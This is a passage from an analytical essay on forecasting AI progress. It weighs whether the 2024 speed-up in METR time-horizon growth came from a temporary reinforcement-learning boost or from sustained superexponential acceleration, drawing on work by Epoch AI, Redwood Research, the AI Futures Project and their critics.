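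The slope is the weak point in this argument. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of the o1 charts, so Ord had to read the slopes off a few points. The slope also depends on the training method. In one study of RL scaling that Epoch AI cites, an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much lower compute than o1 or o3 used. Doubling the slope halves the number of tenfold increases in RL compute needed for a given improvement, so one that used to take 10,000 times as much compute would take only 100 times as much. Epoch AI also considers it likely that OpenAI made little effort to use RL compute efficiently while it was so cheap.

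This reply makes a sudden stop seem less likely, but it doesn't explain why growth would stay as fast as it was during the ramp-up. To keep that pace, companies would have to improve their methods quickly enough to make up for losing a thousandfold yearly increase in compute.

### The cost of running longer chains of thought

RL also lets models make good use of much longer chains of thought, and Ord thinks most of the gains have come from this. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the older Claude model he assumed it was built on. On one set of hard mathematics problems, RL raised the score by 6 percentage points when both models wrote the same number of tokens, and letting the reasoning model write up to 30 times as many raised it by another 28. Longer chains of thought therefore accounted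 for 82% of the gain on those problems, and for 63% and 92% on two other benchmarks.

If most of the faster growth comes from spending more on each answer, it has a natural limit, since nobody has much reason to pay an agent more than a person would charge. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord divides the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the length of that task to get an hourly cost that can be compared with a person's pay. He found moderate evidence that this hourly cost was rising exponentially for the best models.

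Ryan Greenblatt disagrees in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026). A longer task takes more work whoever does it. If an agent spends $3 on a one-hour task and $24 on an eight-hour task, its cost rises eightfold, but so does the cost of hiring a person, so the agent still costs the same fraction of what a person would. Greenblatt counts a gain as inference scaling only when that fraction rises. He suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the other, sustainable kind, though he illustrated this with invented data.

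Another Redwood Research analysis used METR's results to test whether rising spending per task explains the recent trend. It found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost at the 50% horizon had not risen from one leading model to the next. When the analysis capped spending at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons still doubled about every three months. That cap is less than $5 for each hour of work by a person who charges $150 an hour. This is strong evidence against the spending explanation, at least on METR's tasks.

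The cost of reaching a given level of ability is also falling. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. After accounting for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, Epoch AI estimates that the cost fell about threefold in those eight months, and that such costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year.

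On open-ended research, agents do run into the limit Ord describes. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports on a July 2026 test in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up the training of a small language model, starting from a version that volunteers had already made very fast. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed costs about $2,500 when people do the work. The budget at which a person becomes more cost-effective than the model ranged from $0 to $3,300 across the six models. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Returns on spending diminished within a run, but newer models could make use of larger budgets.

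### Longer tasks need longer attempts

Comparing an agent's cost with human pay is useful to a customer but doesn't help a company training a model. Nobody pays the company for the training attempts, which get more expensive as the tasks get longer.

A rough calculation suggests that RL compute limits how fast horizons can keep growing. Suppose that the compute for one attempt grows in proportion to task length, that developers always train on tasks of about the same length relative to the model's horizon, and that each model needs the same number of attempts. Then every doubling of the horizon doubles the compute needed for RL. Once RL compute can grow only fourfold a year, horizons can double only twice a year, or once every six months. If they kept doubling every 3.5 months, a developer could run only about a third as many attempts each year as the year before.

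Time is a limit too, because the steps of an attempt have to happen one after another. Phi-4-reasoning went through 90 rounds of RL, each using attempts by the latest version of the model. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it needs 2.4 hours to attempt a task that takes a person 12 hours, and 90 rounds take nine days. For a task that takes a person a working month, 90 rounds would take about four months.

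Developers can loosen these limits by restarting attempts partway through, as in SPROUT, or by overlapping the rounds. Attempts also take less compute if the agent needs fewer tokens for each hour of human work. So the doubling time could fall below six months, which is already slightly faster than the old trend.

### A slowdown in total compute

All of this assumes that total compute keeps growing fourfold a year. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what would happen if it didn't. They treat the time horizon $Y$ as a function of training compute $C$ multiplied by an efficiency factor $A$, which stands for better algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute $E$:

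$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\beta$ makes new ideas harder to find as algorithms improve, and $\lambda$ sets how much extra experiments help. Dividing the second equation by $A$ gives a growth rate proportional to $A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$. This can stay constant only if $A$ grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as $E$. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of total compute, which grows at rate $g$, the growth rate of the horizon is

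$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. If $\gamma$ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon, so a doubling time of seven months becomes 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether $\gamma$ is constant by looking at two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms and differ only in compute. A single slope accounted for 91% of the remaining variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The evidence is limited because there are only two families, the horizons mostly come from converting scores on other benchmarks, and the line flattens somewhat at the top.

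When the model is applied to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because that horizon starts further behind and more of its growth falls in the slow period.

The model assumes that horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. If their growth rate instead roughly doubled in 2024 while compute kept growing at its old pace, the link between the two changed, and according to the early-2026 forecast, AI progress depends less on compute than people had thought. If the boost is temporary, the old link will return once RL compute stops growing faster than total compute. A slowdown in compute growth after 2028 would then make horizons grow more slowly than their old pace of doubling every seven months.

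Whitfill and colleagues also assume that compute, not research labour, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster without more compute. In an appendix, they add labour to the model and get the same result if growth in labour and compute slows together. But AI systems that do research could keep labour growing after compute growth slows, which would shorten the delays.

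### S-curves fitted to METR's data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) goes further, suggesting that horizons may soon stop growing. The paper fits METR's data with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, is steepest at its inflection point and then levels off. It puts the inflection point at 6 June 2025 for the 15 leading models up to November 2025.

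Later models' results are inconsistent with this date. A sigmoid of this kind is symmetric, so its ceiling is twice its height at the inflection. In June 2025 the curve was still below GPT-5's level, which METR then estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling must be under five hours. The newer task suite raised GPT-5's estimate to 3 hours 34 minutes, and scaling the ceiling equally gives less than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, though the lower end of its interval is 5.3 hours. In May, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours, with a warning about noise, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

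The monthly gains also rose, whereas a curve past its inflection point should add fewer minutes each month. The horizon grew by about 23 minutes a month from o3 to GPT-5, and by about 84 minutes a month from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6.

The sigmoid nevertheless had the smallest mean squared error of all the curves in the paper, at 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR uses its logarithm. A 10% error in GPT-5's horizon adds 188 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating GPT-2's horizon tenfold adds about 0.1. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models and barely reflects five years of steady growth. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that comparing curves fitted in different ways isn't fair, and that they tested every curve on the same data used to fit it.

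Their main model has two sigmoids, one for the base model and one for reasoning:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big(1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\big)$$

An AI model's time horizon depends on its release date through the base model's ability and the added benefit of reasoning, which is zero for models without it. Because the two multiply, reasoning can keep the horizon growing after the base model levels off. In the fit, the base model's inflection falls in November 2024 and that of reasoning on 6 June 2026, a year after the single curve's inflection on 6 June 2025. Evidence against the 2025 date therefore doesn't refute the two-part curve, which stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and then levels off. However, its predictions were already too low in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 came in above the previous trend line, as Lee noted.

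Ge and colleagues present the plateau as a plausible alternative, not a firm prediction. It is a stronger claim than the temporary boost, because growth stops altogether if both sigmoids level off and no breakthrough follows. Under the temporary boost, growth returns to the seven-month pace, so something besides RL must still be lengthening horizons. If pretraining has stalled, as Ord believes, those gains would have to come from new methods or better algorithms.

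### How the early-2026 forecast has fared

For part of 2025, the boost already seemed to be fading. On METR's old suite, the longest horizon took about seven months to double, from o3 in April to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Claude Opus 4.5 then reached 320 minutes on the new suite, and within six months METR reported three times that, about 16 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. At the seven-month pace, the horizon would have been under ten hours by then. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction by METR that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR made the correction before estimating Mythos's horizon, so applying it to the Claude Opus 4.5 figure as well makes the rise look slightly steeper.

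Growth was still fast in the spring of 2026, several months after RL should have run out of room to scale by the simplest version of the calculation. This counts against a sharp fade, but less against a gradual one, because companies need months to train and release a model, and those that had not caught up with xAI could still scale up RL cheaply for a while. The slowdown was also forecast to begin only in 2026.

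Evidence from later in the year is mixed, and it is indirect because TH1.1 could no longer measure the best models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's investigation at Anthropic found faster progress and no sign of a major slowdown in the next 12 months, though METR had little confidence in the second conclusion.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) uses OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that the models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend had implied. A fading boost could explain this, but so could a gap between real work and benchmark tasks. Telling the two explanations apart would require data on how fast the same measure grew in 2024 and 2025.

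## The case for sustained acceleration

On the sustained acceleration reading, the doubling time had been shrinking for years and by 2024 had shrunk enough for people to notice, without any one-time change that year. The best-known defenders of a shrinking doubling time work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and his coauthors considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

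To estimate when the first step would happen, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) extended METR's trend to the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do any coding task as well as a company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. In a little under half of the simulations, the trend accelerated, with each doubling of the time horizon taking 10% less time than the one before.

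### A doubling time that shrinks by a fixed fraction

If the first doubling takes time $T$ and each later one takes a fraction $d$ less than the last, the second takes $T(1-d)$, the third $T(1-d)^2$, and so on. The total for $n$ doublings is

$$S_n = T + T(1-d) + T(1-d)^2 + \dots + T(1-d)^{n-1}$$

Multiplying this by $(1-d)$ and subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except the first term and one new last term, so $d\,S_n = T - T(1-d)^n$, and

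$$S_n = \frac{T\,\big(1-(1-d)^n\big)}{d}$$

As $n$ grows, $(1-d)^n$ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches $T/d$. With $T$ at 3.6 months and $d$ at 10%, the limit is 36 months. Five doublings take 14.7 months, ten take 23.4 and twenty take 31.6. All later doublings together take less than the remaining 4.4 months.

The limit is the date on which the formula stops giving an answer. If the rule holds until then, an AI reaches any finite time horizon before that date, but this doesn't mean it becomes infinitely capable on that day. Twenty doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would already give a time horizon of about 6,300 working years, and nobody could build a task that long or time a person doing it. Anyone who uses the formula has to say how far they trust it.

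The table shows how long it takes to reach various horizons from 12 hours when the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Time horizon reached | Constant doubling time | $d$ = 5% | $d$ = 10% | $d$ = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 13.7 months | 12.7 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 26.6 months | 22.7 | 19.5 | 16.8 |
| Ten working years | 38.5 months | 30.4 | 24.3 | 19.8 |
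| 1,000 working years | 62.4 months | 42.4 | 30.2 | 22.6 |
| Limit | none | 72 | 36 | 24 |

The choice of $d$ hardly matters for time horizons up to a working month, but it matters a great deal beyond a working year. Two people can therefore agree on all the data so far and still disagree by years about when AI will automate some demanding job.

### The values the forecasters used

Lifland and Jurkovic started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. They estimated that the doubling time in March 2025 was 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the projected time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, in December 2028. Lifland gave a probability of 45% to superexponential growth, 45% to exponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic's figures were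 40%, 50% and 10%.

The two forecasters disagreed widely about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was ten working years and Jurkovic's was six weeks. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, that disagreement shifts the forecast date by more than two years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the shift is less than eight months, because the later doublings are so short. The shrinking rule therefore makes the forecast much less sensitive to the required horizon but much more sensitive to $d$, which is also unknown.

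A month after publication, Lifland changed the rule to treat $d$ as uncertain and make the bend more likely as horizons grew. The bend started at the current horizon in only a quarter of simulations. His median date for a superhuman coder in this model moved from August 2027 to February 2029. The new treatment of the bend accounted for only about five months of this delay, most of which came from allowing for diminishing returns to software research.

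The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) replaced calendar time with effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. With the median settings, each doubling of the horizon takes a smaller increase in effective compute than the last. How fast effective compute grows depends on a company's computing power and research effort. With the same forecaster's median settings, the new model predicts a superhuman coder in December 2031, whereas the old one predicted January 2027 with a bend and September 2028 without.

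### Three reasons to expect a bend

If an agent can do tasks only up to a certain length, it must lack some skill that longer tasks need. Going from six-minute to one-hour tasks takes many new skills, but going from one-day to ten-day tasks probably takes far fewer. If AI systems gain the missing skills at a steady rate, each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic thought that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks is smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They weren't sure the same holds for AI, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning. Under their rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, going from a working week to a working year would take about 60% as long as going from an hour to a working week.

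A second argument is that the skills needed for long tasks are general. Someone who can run a month-long project can often run a year-long one, since both consist largely of planning, checking and correcting mistakes. An agent that reliably notices and repairs its own mistakes could in principle keep working for as long as a task requires. In the earlier calculation, where 1% of steps go fatally wrong, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. If training instead lowered the rate by a tenth of a percentage point every quarter, the first halving would take five quarters and the next only two and a half, and after ten quarters no errors would remain to limit the horizon. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* makes a similar argument about software tasks with results that are easy to check, and says the 50% time horizon on such tasks is already well into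 superexponential growth.

AI may also speed up AI research. Agents that write code and run experiments let a company improve its algorithms faster, and the better algorithms produce better agents. Lifland and Jurkovic modelled this speedup separately and applied it to all their simulations, so even the ones they labelled exponential bend upward in calendar time. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic's was 5.5 times.

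If the skills and generality arguments are right, the bend should occur at a particular horizon length. If growth in computing power slowed, the bend would arrive later but at the same horizon, and a company a year behind the leader would reach it about a year later. Benchmarks made up of short questions would not be expected to show it. A bend from AI-assisted research would instead depend on how much AI contributes to research at a particular company. It could begin at any horizon and would also show up on short-question benchmarks, because better algorithms help with everything.

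### Whether the curve explains 2024

AI helped too little with AI research to have caused the speed-up in 2024. Jurkovic guessed that chatbots and coding assistants had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024, and that algorithms accounted for half of all progress. That would make overall progress at most 15% faster, whereas a fall in the doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 months means that time horizons grow 94% faster.

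So if the trend began to curve upward in 2024, the cause has to be the length of the horizon. But the best models then had horizons of a few minutes to 39 minutes, and the generality argument is about people who can handle weeks or months of work. The skills argument fits these short horizons better, since the number of new skills needed could fall gradually at every length.

A smooth curve can match most of the record. Fitting the shrinking-doubling formula exactly through GPT-2, GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gives a $d$ of 6.4%. The doubling time then falls from 8.7 months in early 2019 to 5.0 at the start of 2024 and 3.4 in February 2026, and the limit is in mid-2030. The curve puts o3's horizon at 117 minutes and GPT-5's at 233, while METR measured 121 and 214. On this curve, a straight line fitted only to the latest models would be steeper than one fitted to the whole period, wherever the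 line started.

The smooth curve fits worst in 2024. In the fourteen months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, the horizon of models without long reasoning rose only 1.8-fold, while the curve rises sixfold. The curve also puts o1's horizon at about an hour, compared with METR's estimate of 39 minutes. By April 2025, o3 had caught up with the curve. Slow growth followed by fast growth looks more like the arrival of a new training method than a gradual acceleration, though there are too few models, with error bars too wide, to be sure.

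A $d$ of 10% fits the past much less well. If the next doubling after February 2026 takes 3.6 months, and each earlier doubling took a ninth longer than the next, the best models would have reached GPT-2's two-second horizon in mid-2015, almost four years before GPT-2 came out. The 10% rule could still hold if it begins only at longer horizons, as Lifland's revised version allows, but then the 2024 speed-up would no longer be evidence for it.

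Daniel Kokotajlo, who leans towards superexponential growth on theoretical grounds, came to much the same conclusion in December 2025. In the forecast that accompanied the new model, he gave two reasons to doubt that the speed-up was the start of superexponential growth. Other benchmarks had sped up too, though there is no theoretical reason to expect superexponential growth on those, and the scale-up of RL, which companies couldn't sustain, was a very plausible explanation. He therefore expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average, in line with the temporary boost reading. He still thought it plausible, though not likely, that the speed-up was the "ominous uptick" that should come a year or two before horizons shoot up towards infinity.

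Kokotajlo accepts that AI agents' time horizon will grow superexponentially at some point, but doubts that it was already doing so in 2024.

### Does the horizon have to become infinite?

The AI Futures Project's main theoretical argument is that AI systems will eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make their time horizon infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the trend must at some point rise faster than exponentially, either smoothly or in a sudden jump.

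The argument depends on what a time horizon means. If it is the task length beyond which an employer would do better to hire a person, it becomes infinite once AI is better at everything. METR's horizon is instead based on how often an agent succeeds, whether or not a person would do better. People also fail more often on longer tasks. As long as an AI's success rate falls with task length, its horizon stays finite, even if the AI outperforms every human. Lifland and Jurkovic made this point themselves in a footnote. They added that horizons might still become extremely long, which would give some support to superexponential growth, but that it was unclear how much this showed about the range they were forecasting.

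METR measures a task's length by timing only successful attempts, so the figure leaves out everyone who tried and failed. A commenter on METR's 2025 results gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove after many highly skilled people had failed. An AI that completed half of all tasks measured at ten years might therefore already match or beat the best people, and ordinary exponential growth could reach that level.

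Another commenter compared the time horizon to the thinking time a grandmaster needs to beat the best chess program. That time would have risen steadily until shortly after Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, and then become infinite, even though the quality of the programs' play did not jump. A similar acceleration in AI time horizons would result from measuring AI against people and would be weak evidence of how quickly AI itself was improving.

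If exponential growth can never produce an AI that beats people at tasks of every length, and such an AI will nevertheless arrive, then growth must accelerate before it does. This argument doesn't establish when the acceleration will happen, so it doesn't justify earlier forecasts. Someone who had thought exponential growth was enough should now expect a longer wait.

### titotal's critique and the replies

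In mid-2025, titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, published the most detailed criticism of the AI 2027 curve, pointing out that the limit $T/d$ contains neither the starting horizon nor the required horizon. A Reddit user had changed the simulation's starting point from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which adds about 36 doublings. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, and the median moved only to 2035.

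Lifland replied that the probability of a bend depends on the horizon, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon as far as the nanosecond example does should also lower the probability. His revised model made this easier. The reply addresses the example, but it requires another judgment about where the bend begins.

titotal also objected that the original model treated $d$ as exactly 10%, with no uncertainty and little explanation. To show how little the data say about the shape, titotal fitted two superexponential curves with three adjustable numbers each. Both matched METR's 80% horizons closely. One was the shrinking-doubling curve, with $d$ at 8.4%, and it became infinite before 2030. The other had no such limit, and reached a horizon of a few months by 2030. A co-author of METR's 2025 paper gave a similar reason for leaving superexponential forecasts out of it. The authors would have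 had to rely heavily on prior beliefs, since they couldn't tell whether doublings should speed up by 10% or by 20%.

Some of titotal's objections led to corrections. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that the shrinking gap between finishing a model and releasing it strengthened the case for a bend. titotal showed that the shrinking gap makes recent growth look faster than it was, and Lifland and Jurkovic now call their argument mistaken. Their code also contained an error in how it raised the contribution of AI research between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. They estimate that the error moved the median of their more complex model about nine months earlier.

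titotal thought eleven data points couldn't support a model with so many adjustable parameters, but Lifland thought a forecaster should make a best guess about each factor that matters, because leaving one out is also a guess. Lifland's point is fair, but it means the forecast mostly reflects the forecasters' judgment. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, they acknowledged that it relies substantially on intuition.

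Longer tasks may also involve new difficulties. In the comments on *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, one reader asked how the forecasters knew that tasks longer than 12 or 48 hours don't require some kind of understanding that shorter ones never do. If they do, some later doublings would be harder than earlier ones. Redwood Research took a middle position in its August 2025 forecast. It noted that the skills people use on tasks lasting a day or a week aren't enough for tasks lasting several months, and expected AI to become fully general at longer task lengths than people do. It gave a 10 to 15% chance that, before AI reached 80% reliability on month-long tasks, superexponential growth would make doublings twice as fast as the 170 days it forecast. Kokotajlo put the chance at about 35%.

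### The curve's record since April 2025

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's 80% time horizon at 25 minutes, up from 20 minutes for the best earlier models. A chart published with AI 2027 had shown the horizon reaching four hours by the end of the year, and a reader called the GPT-5 result strong evidence against the superexponential model.

Lifland agreed with titotal that the chart wasn't representative of the model. Its caption gave a 15% reduction in doubling time per doubling, but the model used 10%. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, the 10% rule alone gives a time horizon of about 33 minutes in August and 65 at the end of December. METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from 8 to 65 minutes, so 33 is well within it. A constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives almost the same figure for August, 32 minutes. GPT-5's result was therefore evidence against the chart and slight evidence against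 the assumed pace, but it did not test whether doubling times were getting shorter.

The 80% horizon nevertheless grew more slowly than the forecasters had expected. In the December 2025 model, this alone delayed the predicted arrival of a superhuman coder by about 0.6 years. The forecasters noted that the calculation ignored Claude Opus 4.5's strong result on the 50% horizon.

The forecasters have also graded the scenario as a whole. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that by early 2026 progress on quantitative measures was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging over individual predictions gave 75%, but they considered this a worse indicator. By July, more data had raised the main estimate to about 75%. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70 to 90%, depending on which measures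 they included and how they combined them. The forecasters' largest miss was on public awareness of AI, which does not directly affect how quickly AI improves.

Running at 75% of the predicted pace stretches the curve without changing its shape: the original 45-month limit would become 60 months, with $d$ still at 10%. These grades therefore suggest that the scenario's dates are too early, but they don't show whether doublings are shrinking. The rise from 65% to 75% or more means that progress moved closer to the scenario's pace during 2026, although the set of measures changed between the two assessments. Naam disputes that the gap is closing, because OpenAI's results on real research tasks fell further behind the scenario from June to October.

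### From horizon length to research speed

During 2026, the forecasters came to rely less on the shape of METR's curve. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered its estimate of the recent doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, and it doesn't have to be as fast or cheap as a superhuman coder.

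A shorter doubling time can have much of the same effect on forecasts as superexponential growth. In December, Kokotajlo calculated that replacing his superexponential curve with an exponential one would delay the automated coder by five years, to 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months, the exponential curve reached that milestone in 2030.

By August, the group preferred a different measure. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lists two serious weaknesses in forecasting from time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree so strongly about superexponential growth that they forecast vastly different dates from the same data.

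The new measure is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, putting the date around May 2028. This calculation assumes a constant doubling time. The forecasters expect the doubling time for uplift to shorten somewhat, but think this matters much less than it does for time horizons.

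Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecasts sharply in November, after METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they calculated that if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. By this they mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously put the chance of such an AI before 2029 at 50%. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions.

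Others shortened their forecasts but did not go as far. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He also thinks much of the change in forecasts was overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing faster progress inside their companies.

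The November forecasts depend on AI speeding up research and hardly at all on longer tasks becoming easier to master. They could therefore be right even if RL caused all of the 2024 speed-up. In that case, horizon growth would have sped up twice for unrelated reasons, and a smooth curve through both speed-ups would fit the data without showing that they were separate.

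## Whether the data show a break or a curve

In April 2026, Epoch AI made the most thorough attempt to determine whether the data show a break or a smooth curve by fitting both. It used eight curves and four measures of AI ability.

Two of the four measures were the ECI and METR's 50% time horizon on TH1.1. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML V2, the coding test that gives a model five attempts and no tools. Epoch AI took the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line on that measure means the time horizon grew exponentially.

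### Eight curves and a forecasting test

In the table, $y$ is the measure, $t$ is time, and the fit adjusts the other letters.

| Curve | Formula | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| One straight line | $y = a + bt$ | No change of pace |
| Two lines by model type | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump and a new slope |
| Line with at most one bend | Two joined lines | A new slope without a jump |
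| Log-augmented line | $y = a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | $y = a + bt + ct^2$ | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | $y = a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p > 1$ | Acceleration of adjustable strength |
| Exponential | $y = a + be^{ct}$ | Pace rises by a fixed percentage a year |
| Hyperbolic | $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Infinite on the date $t_0$ |

The hyperbolic curve is the closest match to the AI 2027 rule that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Both become infinite on a fixed date, though the hyperbola climbs more steeply as the date approaches.

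A curve with more adjustable parameters fits past data more easily, so Epoch AI scored the curves on their forecasts. For the time horizon, it first fitted each curve to AI models released up to January 2024 and compared the forecast with the time horizons of models released in the following six months. It then repeated this through the rest of the record, adding one model at a time and refitting the curve. Its broad conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, one of which counted only the main numbered releases of three companies.

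To test how robust each winning curve was, Epoch AI left out one model at a time, or a tenth of the record when it used daily values. Any curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials joined the group of best-performing curves. This is a low threshold, because with fewer than 20 models a curve can join the group by beating the winner in a single trial.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the data best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well on each of these measures, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best.

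The two-line curve had some advantage in this comparison because it used each new model's type as well as its release date, while the smooth curves used only the date. That advantage has since disappeared because nearly all leading models are now reasoning models. For forecasts made today, the two-line curve is a straight line through recent models.

### What the winning curve implies

A jump followed by a steeper line is close to the one-time shift. DeepSeek made R1 by training its earlier model V3 further, mostly with RL, so comparing the two gives a rough idea of the jump's size. In METR's results, as listed by Epoch AI, V3 has a time horizon of 18 minutes and R1 has one of 27 minutes. The increase is about half a doubling, or two months' growth at the recent pace, though the error bars overlap heavily.

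The study can't test the temporary boost, because none of the eight curves speeds up and then slows down again. The two-line result therefore supports the one-time shift and the temporary boost equally. Ge and colleagues did fit curves that level off. They also proved that if several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points are multiplied together, the product grows exponentially at first, slows as it passes each inflection and stops growing after the last. A long run of exponential growth can therefore be followed by a plateau if new methods stop arriving.

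For judging whether acceleration is sustained, the curves that fit almost as well as the best one matter more than the best fit itself. Six months is too short for these curves to separate. If the doubling time is now 3.6 months and each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon after six months would be less than 5% above what a constant doubling time would give. That gap is much smaller than the usual error in a single horizon, which METR (2026) estimates at about a factor of two in each direction.

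Jonas Moss reached a similar conclusion by another method in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). He jointly estimated each task's difficulty and each model's ability, and let ability follow a straight line, a quadratic, a power law or a curve that levels off. All four fitted METR's TH1.1 data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The straight line reaches a time horizon of 125 years around July 2032, while the quadratic reaches it around December 2029. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date. His Bayesian analysis needed a starting guess for that date, and the data hardly changed it.

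The TH1.1 data start at about the time of the speed-up, so Moss's straight line represents a steady fast rate since then. When he added older models, he found a kink just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) that a single smooth trend fit poorly. He didn't fit a line with a break to the longer record. Thomas Kwa of METR guessed in reply that the best fits over the whole period would be a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law.

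WeirdML's steady progress is only weak evidence that RL aimed at other kinds of task caused the speed-up. The first forecast for WeirdML already used models up to January 2025, four months after the first reasoning models came out, so the test was very unlikely to detect a change in 2024.

### Dating the break

In an earlier analysis of the ECI, Epoch AI tried to date the change. It fitted two joined lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record between December 2021 and December 2025, testing 5,000 possible dates for the bend. The best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The record score rose about 85% faster after that date than before, which Epoch AI's summary rounds to 90%.

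A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so the improvement has to be large enough to justify the extra numbers. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a common way to judge this:

$$\mathrm{BIC} = n\ln\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n}\right) + k\ln n$$

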